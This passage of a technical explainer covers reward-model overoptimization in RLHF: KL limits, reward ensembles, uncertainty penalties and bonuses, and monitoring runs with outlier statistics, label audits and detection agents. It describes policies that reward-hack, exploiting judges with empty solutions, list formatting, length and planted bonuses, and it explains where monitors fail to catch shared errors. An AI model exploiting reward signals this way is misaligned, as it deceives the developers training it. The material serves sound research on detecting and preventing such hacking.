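Here $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are constants fitted to each reward model, and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is unrelated to the penalty's $\beta$. The curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d - \beta_{\text{RL}}$, is zero. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is 0.4, the peak is at $\log d = 1.5$, which is a KL divergence of $e^3$, or about 20. The gain in gold reward there is 1.79. The policy already has 85% of this gain at a KL divergence of 5, and has lost all of it by about 148.

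Modeling the scores of the reference policy's outputs as a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ explains the early rise with the square root of the KL divergence. Under the optimal policy for a penalty $\beta$, the average score is higher by $s^2/\beta$, and the KL divergence is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. The gain is therefore $s\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$.

This calculation also helps to explain why the true reward falls only with a particular kind of error. Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent error, and the reward and error follow bell curves with the same spread. Half the gain in score then comes from error, but the other half comes from true reward, which keeps rising however far the policy moves. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be related to quality or be unusually large among the highest scores. A bad output with an extreme score, such as an empty solution that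 a judge accepts, meets the second condition.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty improves the trade-off. With a penalty, the policy scored higher on the reward model at the same KL divergence, but they measured no improvement in gold reward. The penalty acted much like stopping the run earlier. This suggests that a penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but doesn't improve its outputs at a given distance, though they cautioned that the result could depend on their training settings.

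A limit on the average KL divergence also gives only crude protection against a single bad output. A policy that always gives the same response to a prompt, one with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, has a KL divergence of $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2, on that prompt. This is less than half the distance to the peak in the example above. Many small, harmless changes of wording could produce the same KL divergence.

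Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but didn't find a clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and assumes that a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. The KL limit caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, by the same reasoning as above. The data impose a separate cap. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and a policy can't knowingly choose anything better than the best of those. On average, the best of $n$ draws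 is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, which leads to the bound

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

With 300,000 comparisons and one response in 1,000 relevant, the logarithm is 6.4, so increasing the KL divergence beyond 6.4 can't raise the bound above 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would increase the useful KL limit only to 8.7 and the bound by 17%. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to increase the KL limit with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller limit wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

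They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain and fitted much better than laws in which the gain grows in proportion to the number of comparisons or to its square root. Unlike the 2022 curve, the revision lets developers relate the KL limit to their data.

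The bound describes the best possible use of the comparisons, so a reward model that over-scores something outside its data can do much worse. A limit of 6.4 would still have allowed the 69% takeover in the first example, which needed only 5.7. The experiments are also unlikely to include such an output. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of updating one step by step, and a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in only 6% of sets of 600 samples. In reinforcement learning, every update changes what the policy samples next, so an output missing from the first 600 responses can become common a few hundred steps later.

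## Measuring uncertainty and deciding how to act on it

The takeover example began with a score of 5 for a response that deserved 0. A developer who could estimate how uncertain that score was could discount it, or send the response to a rater, before the policy learned from it. This requires a measure of uncertainty and a rule for acting on it. The two main rules are pessimism, which lowers the reward of uncertain outputs so that the policy avoids them, and optimism, which raises it so that the policy explores them.

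### Missing data and divided raters

A reward model can give a 50% chance that response A beats response B for two reasons. Raters may have compared many similar pairs, such as a short answer against a detailed one, and split evenly. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Or raters may never have seen anything like A or B, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Collecting more labels reduces epistemic uncertainty, but in the aleatoric case it would only confirm the even split. Raters often disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%.

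One probability from one reward model can't separate the two kinds. A reward ensemble, several reward models trained for the same job, can do so in principle. If member $i$ gives a probability $p_i$ that A wins, and the $k$ members average $\bar{p}$, the variance of the rater's choice splits into two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

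The first part is the disagreement among raters that the members predict, and the second is the members' disagreement with each other. If three members all give 0.5, the total of 0.25 comes entirely from predicted disagreement among raters. If they give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the total is still 0.25, but about 0.11 of it comes from disagreement among the members, which suggests that the data didn't determine the answer.

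The separation is less clear in practice. When Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels at random, their reward models disagreed much more from the start of policy training, probably because each model fitted the random mistakes a little differently. High disagreement can therefore come from noisy labels as well as from missing data.

### How an ensemble detects missing data

Ensemble members need some source of variety. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), which trains networks to predict what an environment will do next, gives each network different starting weights and a different random resample of the data. Plentiful data pushes the networks toward the same answer, but where there is none, their predictions spread out because each depends on the network's starting weights and the examples it drew. The same reasoning applies to reward models, so a wide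 spread in their scores serves as a warning that an output is unfamiliar.

The constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined for each prompt can distort this spread. Suppose one member scores two responses 12 and 11, and another scores them 2 and 1. The members agree completely about the comparison, but the variance of their scores for the first response is 25. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the minimum or median of such scores is meaningless. The paper adds a small training penalty on the square of the sum of each pair's scores, which in this example pulls both members' scores toward 0.5 and −0.5.

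### Reward models that agree until training begins

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much variety an ensemble needs. They pretrained five copies of T5, a small language model, at each of three sizes. At each size, the copies differed only in the pretraining seed, the random number that determines the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size.

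The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Differences appeared when the researchers used the reward models to choose outputs. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. The response that one reward model scored highest got much lower scores from those with other pretraining seeds than from those with the same pretraining seed. As the policy trained with reinforcement learning, the reward models agreed less about how to rank its summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

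Pretraining seeds therefore provide more useful variety than fine-tuning seeds, and ensembles that varied them performed better. The researchers used each reward model or ensemble to choose among several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with the starting policy's output. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with five that differed in pretraining seed. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score often fell late in training with single reward models and fine-tuning ensembles, but with pretraining ensembles it fell only when the members were the smallest size.

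The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. Evaluation with a separate language model that had never seen this data showed more overoptimization. Pretraining several language models is also expensive, and most developers who build an ensemble vary only the cheaper fine-tuning stage.

### Errors that every member shares

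Even the pretraining ensembles failed in five ways that Eisenstein and colleagues identified by hand. In dialogue, about half of the policy's answers ended up as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Policies trained on summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since saying less leaves less room for error. Every reward model in an ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores didn't remove the error.

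The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the data. For example, if preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, every model in the ensemble may have learned that longer is better. They would all then apply this rule to lengths that no rater saw, and agree because they make the same mistake.

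Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the point precisely. Suppose each of $J$ judges scores an output with an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all judges and the $u_j$ are independent of it and of each other. Then

$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

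Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores for one output. It measures only the errors that differ between judges, which are also the only errors that averaging reduces. If the judges share all their error, they agree perfectly, and their average is no more accurate than one judge's score.

Analyzing the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a bias that all the judges share. If every judge over-scores lists by 2 points, the scores are the same as if lists really were 2 points better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as an answer key or a human label.

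The formula also shows how little extra judges can add. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, then $J$ judges are worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four judges was worth about 1.5. In the equal-variance formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be too low, however. They measured the errors against another learned judge, and they prove that noise in such a yardstick looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

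They also had five judges choose among 32 solutions to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Averaging the five judges' scores selected a correct solution for 2.8 percentage points more problems than a single judge did on average, and the chosen solutions were over-scored by less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores, including taking the minimum and penalizing disagreement, clearly chose better solutions than the plain average. The model that wrote the solutions got only about 3% right, so these comparisons depend on few correct answers.

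### Lowering the reward of uncertain outputs

Coste and colleagues tested two pessimistic rules on an ensemble of $k$ reward models. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score that any member gives:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(x, y) = \min_i R_i(x, y)$$

Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$R_{\text{UWO}}(x, y) = \bar{R}(x, y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i(x, y) - \bar{R}(x, y)\big)^2$$

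A suitable value of $\lambda$ for the second rule depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

Both rules work well against an output that only one member overrates. Suppose three members score a bad answer 2, 2 and 9, and a familiar, decent answer 4, 4 and 4. The bad answer has the higher plain mean, at 4.3 to 4. The decent answer still scores 4 under both rules, but the bad answer's worst-case score is 2, and its penalized score with $\lambda$ at 0.5 is −1.1.

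The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the true reward, and ensembles of five smaller models that differed only in fine-tuning seed. One test chose the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With 25% of the labels flipped, averaging the models' scores led to overoptimization, but neither pessimistic rule did. By the end, the ensembles performed about 75% better than a typical single reward model with these noisy labels and about 30% better with clean ones.

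Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, both rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large, and the policy then learned noticeably less. Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, disagreement grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy trained on the plain mean, but to only about 1.2 times with the variance penalty. Policies trained on the mean evidently moved toward outputs that some members scored too highly.

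Coste and colleagues report more encouraging results than Eisenstein and colleagues, who found little difference between the mean and the more conservative rules. The label noise in Coste and colleagues' experiments may explain part of the gap. Randomly flipped labels cause ensemble members to make different errors, which a variance penalty can detect. But the penalty can't detect errors that all members share because they learned the same consistent tendency in human preferences, such as a mild liking for length.

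The following example shows what a variance penalty does when the members share an error. Three reward models score a familiar output, a good output of a new kind, and an exploit that all three overrate. The last column uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Output | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Novel and good | 2, 6, 7 | 5.0 | 2 | 2.7 |
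| Shared exploit | 7, 7, 8 | 7.3 | 7 | 7.2 |

The novel output has a variance of 4.67, so it loses 2.3 points and falls below the familiar output. The exploit has a variance of 0.22 and loses only 0.1. Both pessimistic rules therefore reject the good novel output and keep the exploit.

The penalty can even make training reinforce the exploit more strongly. If the three outputs form a group, and the algorithm subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, penalizing the mean scores raises the exploit's advantage from +1.9 to +2.6 and lowers the novel output's from −0.4 to −2.0. A weaker penalty would do less harm, and with $\lambda$ below about 0.21, the novel output still scores above the familiar one, though below the exploit.

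### Exploring where labels teach most

The three reward models' scores of 2, 6 and 7 indicate that the existing labels don't determine how good the novel output is. Labeling the novel output would settle a disagreement of several points, while labeling the familiar one again would probably confirm what all three already predict. Optimistic methods therefore lead the policy toward outputs like the novel one, so that a rater can judge them.

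Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added the ensemble's standard deviation to the reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \bar{r} + c_t\,\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_k), \qquad c_t = c_0(1-d)^t$$

The bonus shrinks because its coefficient $c_t$ decays at a rate $d$ with each training step $t$, and because new labels bring the members' scores closer together. The experiments used three reward models on simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program as the rater. With 5,000 comparisons, the success rate rose from 66% to 80% for unlocking a door and from 94% to 99% for opening a drawer. Each figure is an average of five runs. The 80% has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce, so the improvement on the door is uncertain.

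Over many rounds of labelling, ensemble members trained together can converge on similar predictions, which makes the bonus less informative. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) describes this problem and a method to prevent it, which tests each member on the newest preferences before retraining and includes a step that resets members.

The source of the uncertainty also matters. More labels will not remove persistent disagreement among raters, so a policy that earns a bonus for this disagreement may keep returning to outputs that will always divide opinion. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure for its reward ensemble that separates out the uncertainty due to missing data. The method also learns to predict how the environment responds to actions and how much reward will follow later. Its planner simulates possible courses of action and favours those with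 high predicted reward and high uncertainty in any of the three kinds of prediction. The method also chooses pairs of clips to label by looking for both high predicted reward and high uncertainty about that reward.

The bonus affects only the planner's choices. A separate policy trains on the predicted reward without the bonus and takes over once the label budget runs out. On simulated robot-arm tasks, this approach in most cases succeeded earlier than methods without such planning, again with a program as the rater.

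Language models need a different approach, because there are too many possible responses to search for the most uncertain one. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO takes the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward. The policy's probabilities then imply a score for every response, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and training adjusts the probabilities until the scores fit the comparisons.

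In the online version of DPO, raters keep comparing fresh samples from the current policy. Xie and colleagues prove that this can still fail. In a problem with only two possible responses, they construct a reference policy that rarely gives the better one. With a substantial probability, every policy remains clearly worse than the best one for at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. That is about 260 rounds if $\beta$ is 0.02 and about 134,000 if it is 0.01. A weak KL penalty doesn't help if the policy never samples the better response.

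Their remedy changes one line of the algorithm. In each round, a rater compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The next policy $\pi$ then minimizes

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i) + \text{the usual DPO loss}$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the reference policy's response in round $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the exploration. The first term moves probability away from the kinds of response that the reference already produces, unless the comparisons show that those are better. In effect, the policy assumes that untried responses are good until a label contradicts this. Xie and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the method finds a nearly optimal policy efficiently even if the reference rarely produces good responses. In a small experiment, it matched other methods while using far fewer comparisons.

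Uncertainty bonuses and exploratory preference optimization both require someone to label what the policy finds. The earlier bad answer, with scores of 2, 2 and 9, has a mean of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 3.3. Adding the two gives it 7.6, well above the familiar answer's 4. If a rater then judges the bad answer, the third reward model can be trained to lower its score of 9, and the bonus shrinks. If the reward models are frozen, the bonus stays and the policy learns to give bad answers.

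There is also evidence against relying on disagreement to choose what to label. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier test by Gleave and Irving, where using an ensemble to select comparisons for a language reward model did no better than random selection, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. Eisenstein and colleagues mention a possible reason, which is that the ensemble members shared one pretrained model. The robot experiments don't contradict this, because their reward networks started from different random weights and a program supplied consistent labels.

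### Keeping to outputs that the data supports

The ensemble methods treat an output as unfamiliar when their reward models disagree about it, so they miss unfamiliar outputs on which the models make the same error. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates directly whether the reward model's training data contains anything similar to a given output. Its reward model has one output layer that gives the score and another that predicts the next token in the rated responses. The second layer therefore estimates $\pi_{\text{data}}$, the policy that wrote those responses.

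A token is supported if this estimate gives it a probability above zero after the preceding text. During policy training, supported tokens keep their usual value, meaning the total reward that the policy can expect after choosing them. Unsupported tokens get the lowest possible value:

$$Q(s, a) = \begin{cases} \text{the usual value} & \text{if } \pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

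Here $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next token. Unlike a KL penalty, this rule doesn't penalize a token that is rare under the reference policy but common in the rated responses.

To test whether support predicts reliability, Dai and colleagues collected responses from throughout policy training and paired each with the initial policy's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the later response contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when it contained at least one unsupported token. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of three sizes. The gold reward kept rising with their method, while most of the alternatives overoptimized. The alternatives included a KL penalty and four-member ensembles with each of Coste and colleagues' pessimistic rules.

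Support handles some exploits better than disagreement does. Few rated responses stop right after "Thought process:", so a token that ends the response there would have little support, no matter how many judges accept it. But list-style answers made up 8% of Eisenstein and colleagues' preference data, so every token in such an answer could have support even if the policy used lists far too often.

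The rule also discourages responses that are both new and correct. The dot argument for the sum of odd numbers would probably contain unsupported tokens, and the policy would learn to avoid it without anyone finding out that it was correct. A language model's output layer never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so an implementation needs a cutoff below which tokens count as unsupported, and a higher cutoff excludes more novel responses. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response, and that their method assumes the reward model is reliable within its data.

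### Whether early caution can backfire

Developers often train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons before using reinforcement learning. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a more cautious first stage, with a higher $\beta$, made the second stage less safe, even though it should keep the policy close to familiar outputs. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, then trained each version against the average score of three smaller reward models and measured its true accuracy on mathematics problems. They measured damage by adding up, over the run, how far the learned reward, relative to its starting level, exceeded the true reward. This total was 31.1 with the lowest $\beta$, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the highest. The learned reward also pulled ahead of the true reward sooner when $\beta$ was higher.

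Their measurements offer little support for their explanation. They suggest that caution makes the policy's outputs less varied, which pushes it toward the reward models' blind spots. But entropy, which measures how varied a policy's choices are, was almost identical for the three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82. The most cautious policy's outputs were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, although the reward models disagreed more about them.

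The damage figures are also fragile. The learned reward was below the true reward for most of each run, and the damage total counts only the exceptions. The penalty in the second stage also increased with $\beta$, so the experiment didn't vary early caution alone. The experiment covered only three settings and one model family, so the result is a reason to test the usual assumption, but it doesn't establish that caution causes reward hacking.

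### Requiring more confidence before counting a success

A simpler form of pessimism needs only one reward model. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to stack blocks, open books, wipe a whiteboard, scoop snacks and draw circles. To save time on the real robot, they used a video model to generate 500 simulated attempts per task in each round. A vision-language model judged whether each attempt succeeded, and they trained the policy on the attempts it judged successful.

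When the researchers asked the judge for a yes or no, it accepted too many failures. Of 40 attempts that they labelled by hand, it accepted 23, and 8 of those were failures. They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report that this substantially reduced the number of accepted failures.

A strict threshold rejects more real successes, but this does less harm here than in GRPO, because the policy only imitates accepted attempts and rejected ones don't affect it. A developer who can easily generate hundreds of attempts can tolerate losing some good ones, but a method that the judge always rejects will never enter the training data.

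After two rounds, the average success rate rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy trained only on successful real attempts. The comparison measures the benefit of the imagined attempts as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the threshold contributed. A threshold also relies on the judge's confidence, which can be too high on unfamiliar outputs. If the judge gives a failure a 0.95 probability of success, a cutoff of 0.8 won't exclude it.

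### Frozen and retrained reward models

Pessimism suits a frozen reward model. Nobody will correct the model's errors during the run, so the policy gains nothing by exploring outputs the model is unsure about and may learn to exploit those errors. Coste and colleagues' results support using an ensemble with a variance penalty or a worst-case rule, combined with a small KL penalty. Restricting the policy to supported outputs is an alternative when the main concern is errors that the ensemble members share. Either approach may also eliminate good outputs of a new kind.

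Optimism suits a reward model that developers keep retraining, provided that labels on the new outputs arrive before the policy has learned much from the wrong scores. Developers can also combine optimism and pessimism in one run by using one score to choose outputs for labeling and another to update the policy. Nabail and colleagues' method already partly separates these two steps, and it stops exploring when the labels run out. A developer could go further and subtract a penalty for uncertainty in the update while still sending the most uncertain outputs to raters. Coste and colleagues leave open whether pessimistic ensembles help as much when the reward model is retrained.

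An exploit that three reward models score 7, 7 and 8 can survive under both rules. The models disagree so little that a bonus for disagreement adds less than half a point to its score, and a developer who labels only the most disputed outputs may never check it. The developer therefore also has to label some outputs that all the reward models score highly.

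## Monitoring the reward model during a run

A developer can monitor whether the policy's outputs are unfamiliar, whether their scores are wrong, and whether the policy is getting worse at its task. Any one of these can happen without the others. The random token strings in Zhang and colleagues' tests were unfamiliar, but the reward model correctly scored them far below real answers. The list-style answers that spread in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue runs were familiar, but the reward model scored them too high. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems, the judge missed many correct answers, yet the policy improved. In *Unlocking the Critic*, the average reward matched training accuracy while held-out accuracy fell.

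### Detecting unfamiliar outputs from their scores

A detector of unfamiliar outputs needs no labels, so a developer can run it on every sample. Disagreement within a reward ensemble can serve this purpose, but it requires several reward models. LeVine and colleagues tested a detector that needs only one. If two responses to a prompt score $r_0$ and $r_1$, the energy score of the pair is

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\right)$$

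A higher energy score is supposed to mean that the pair is less like the training data. The formula comes from classification, where a network gives each input one number per class. Training raises a class's number for inputs that resemble that class's examples, so an input that resembles no class gets low numbers for all of them and a high energy score.

LeVine and colleagues applied the detector to their translated summaries. AUROC here measures how well the energy score ranks translated cases above all-English ones.

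| Prompt | Responses | AUROC | False alarms when the detector catches 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Translated | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Translated | English | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 77.1% | 60.2% |

These error rates are too high for the detector to work as an alarm. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs have unfamiliar responses. A threshold that catches 95 of them also flags about 7,080 of the familiar pairs, so only 1.3% of the flagged pairs are unfamiliar, compared with 1% of all pairs. Heavily garbled text was easier to detect, but a person would notice it without a detector.

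A more basic problem is that the detector treats high reward scores as a sign of familiarity, although training raises a response's score because people prefer it. Two ordinary but poor answers that score −2 and −3 have an energy of 1.7, while two exploits that score 7 and 8 have an energy of −8.3, so the detector treats the exploits as far more familiar. As a policy learns to exploit the reward model, the scores of its outputs rise and their energy falls. The translation test couldn't reveal this weakness because nobody had selected the translations for their high scores. The energy score also shifts with the additive constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined.

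The distribution of scores is still worth watching. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking it along with rejection rates and disagreement among verifiers. A sudden cluster of very high scores is worth investigating, although a policy that has really improved can also produce one.

KL divergence also needs no labels, but an exploit may barely change it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of a sycophantic tone.

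### Outliers in a learned representation

A reward model's internal representation of a response contains much more information than its final score. Most of this information has nothing to do with quality, so an unusual representation may reflect only an unusual topic. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents InfoRM, a reward model designed to discard the irrelevant information.

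InfoRM compresses each prompt and response into 128 or 256 numbers, with some random noise, and calculates the reward from those numbers alone. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, its training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(s \mid y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where $s$ is the compressed representation and $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is a standard bell curve for each number. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second is zero only if every response has the same distribution of representations, in which case $s$ carries no information about the response. Training therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the prediction of preferences enough to offset the penalty. This trade-off is called an information bottleneck, and $\beta$ sets how strict it is.

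Miao and colleagues then measure how many of the policy's responses are outliers:

1. They calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the representations of responses from the policy before reinforcement learning.
2. For each response from the policy in training, they calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, $d^2 = (s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)$.
3. They flag the response if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among the earlier responses.
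4. They report the share of flagged responses, which they call the Mahalanobis outlier probability.

The Mahalanobis distance $d$ measures each deviation from the mean relative to the usual spread. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and a response differs from the mean by 2 on both. The first feature adds 1 to $d^2$ and the second adds 16. If the earlier representations follow a 128-dimensional Gaussian, their $d^2$ averages 128, and only 1% of them exceed about 168.

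The researchers tested the method with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, needlessly cautious or far off topic. The hacked responses were consistently outliers in InfoRM's representation, while the other responses from the trained policies stayed close to the earlier ones. When policies trained against a standard reward model, the outlier share was low at first and then rose sharply. In GPT-4's comparisons, using this rise to decide when to stop produced better policies than training to the end or using a KL penalty. InfoRM can therefore monitor a run even when another model supplies the reward.

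The same idea didn't work with a standard reward model's representation, where outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. To use the statistic, a developer therefore has to train a reward model with a bottleneck, at least for monitoring, instead of relying on an existing standard one.

GPT-4's three criteria make this an easier test than detecting many real exploits would be. Repetitive and off-topic responses differ from ordinary ones in obvious ways, whereas a mild excess of lists or flattery might stay within the normal range. The experiments also have no separate category for good responses of a new kind, such as the dot argument for the sum of odd numbers, so they don't measure how often the statistic would flag them.

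Miao and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward, a form of pessimism that improved their policies further. But training now pushes the policy to keep the distance small, so a small distance is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this adversarial tension as a basic problem of monitoring during training.

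### Auditing scores with trusted labels

To find out whether scores are wrong, a developer has to compare some of them with labels from a better source, such as an expert, an answer key or a real trial on a robot. Agnihotri and Kapoor had an ideal version of this check, because the answer key they logged at zero weight covered every sample and let them compute the on-policy ECE. Most tasks have no answer key, so the developer can get labels for only a small subset of samples.

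The sample has to come from the current policy's responses to the training prompts. Razin and colleagues point out that the reward model scores only these responses during training, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other prompts and responses can be misleading.

If an error affects a share $p$ of outputs, the chance that $n$ random outputs include at least one case is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance,

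$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1 - p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a 95% chance of seeing an error at least once, a random sample needs 299 labeled outputs if the error affects 1% of outputs, and about 3,000 if it affects 0.1%. Measuring how often the error occurs takes more labels. If 3 of 300 outputs have wrong scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

A single audit at the start of a run, even a large one, will probably miss a style that appears once in 10,000 outputs, but repeated audits can find it as it spreads. If its share grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, the style makes up about 1.3% of outputs 20 steps before it reaches half of them. An audit of 300 outputs at that point has a 98% chance of including at least one example, so auditing every 20 steps would be enough in this case.

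Accuracy can also decline gradually across all kinds of outputs. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which an answer earned a reward if it matched the policy's most common answer to the question. The share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. A developer would have had to audit the rewards at several steps to see the decline in accuracy.

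An overall error rate doesn't show which scores the errors occur at, so it helps to divide the sample by score. In this made-up audit, the developer labels 100 outputs from each of three score bands.

| Reward | Share of all outputs | Wrong scores among 100 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.8 | 20% | 10, all over-scored |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 30% | 4, mixed |
| Below 0.2 | 50% | 2, both under-scored |

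The estimated error rate is 4.2% when each band is weighted by its share of outputs. The unweighted rate of 5.3% is too high because the audit oversampled the top band.

Labeling only the top band is the most efficient way to find over-scored outputs, but it misses every correct answer that the reward model scores low. If the dot argument always gets a reward of 0.1, it will never appear in the top band. In the example, such answers could make up 1% of all outputs. If they make up 2% of the bottom band, the developer needs about 150 labels there for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

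Grouping the same labels by type of output, such as solution method, length, language or format, can reveal a pattern that is hard to see when they are grouped by score band. For example, four errors in 300 outputs look like ordinary noise, but not if only five of those outputs end right after an opening phrase and all four errors are among them.

### Cheaper substitutes for an audit

A second model can learn to predict where the reward model is wrong. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) describes one for robot policies that train on simulated video of possible actions. The researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and used it to score a separate set of attempts. They compared the scores with what happened when the robot carried out the actions, then trained an "auditor" to recognize high scores that didn't match the results. The auditor can check every output with little compute. But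 it learns to detect only scores that are too high, and like the reward model, it can fail when the policy produces attempts unlike those in its training data.

A language model can also search the training logs for suspicious changes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known flaws in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on an LLM judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a particular feature (certain words, a certain format, blessing phrases or self-praise). The judge's score without the bonus served as the true reward. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The researchers counted exploitation as starting once the gap between the two rewards and the feature's frequency among high-scoring outputs had both passed set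 thresholds, which happened between steps 68 and 478.

The detection agent had access to the rubrics and the log of prompts, outputs and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early outputs with late ones, hypothesized what had changed, measured how often the change appeared and narrowed down when it began. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference date in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

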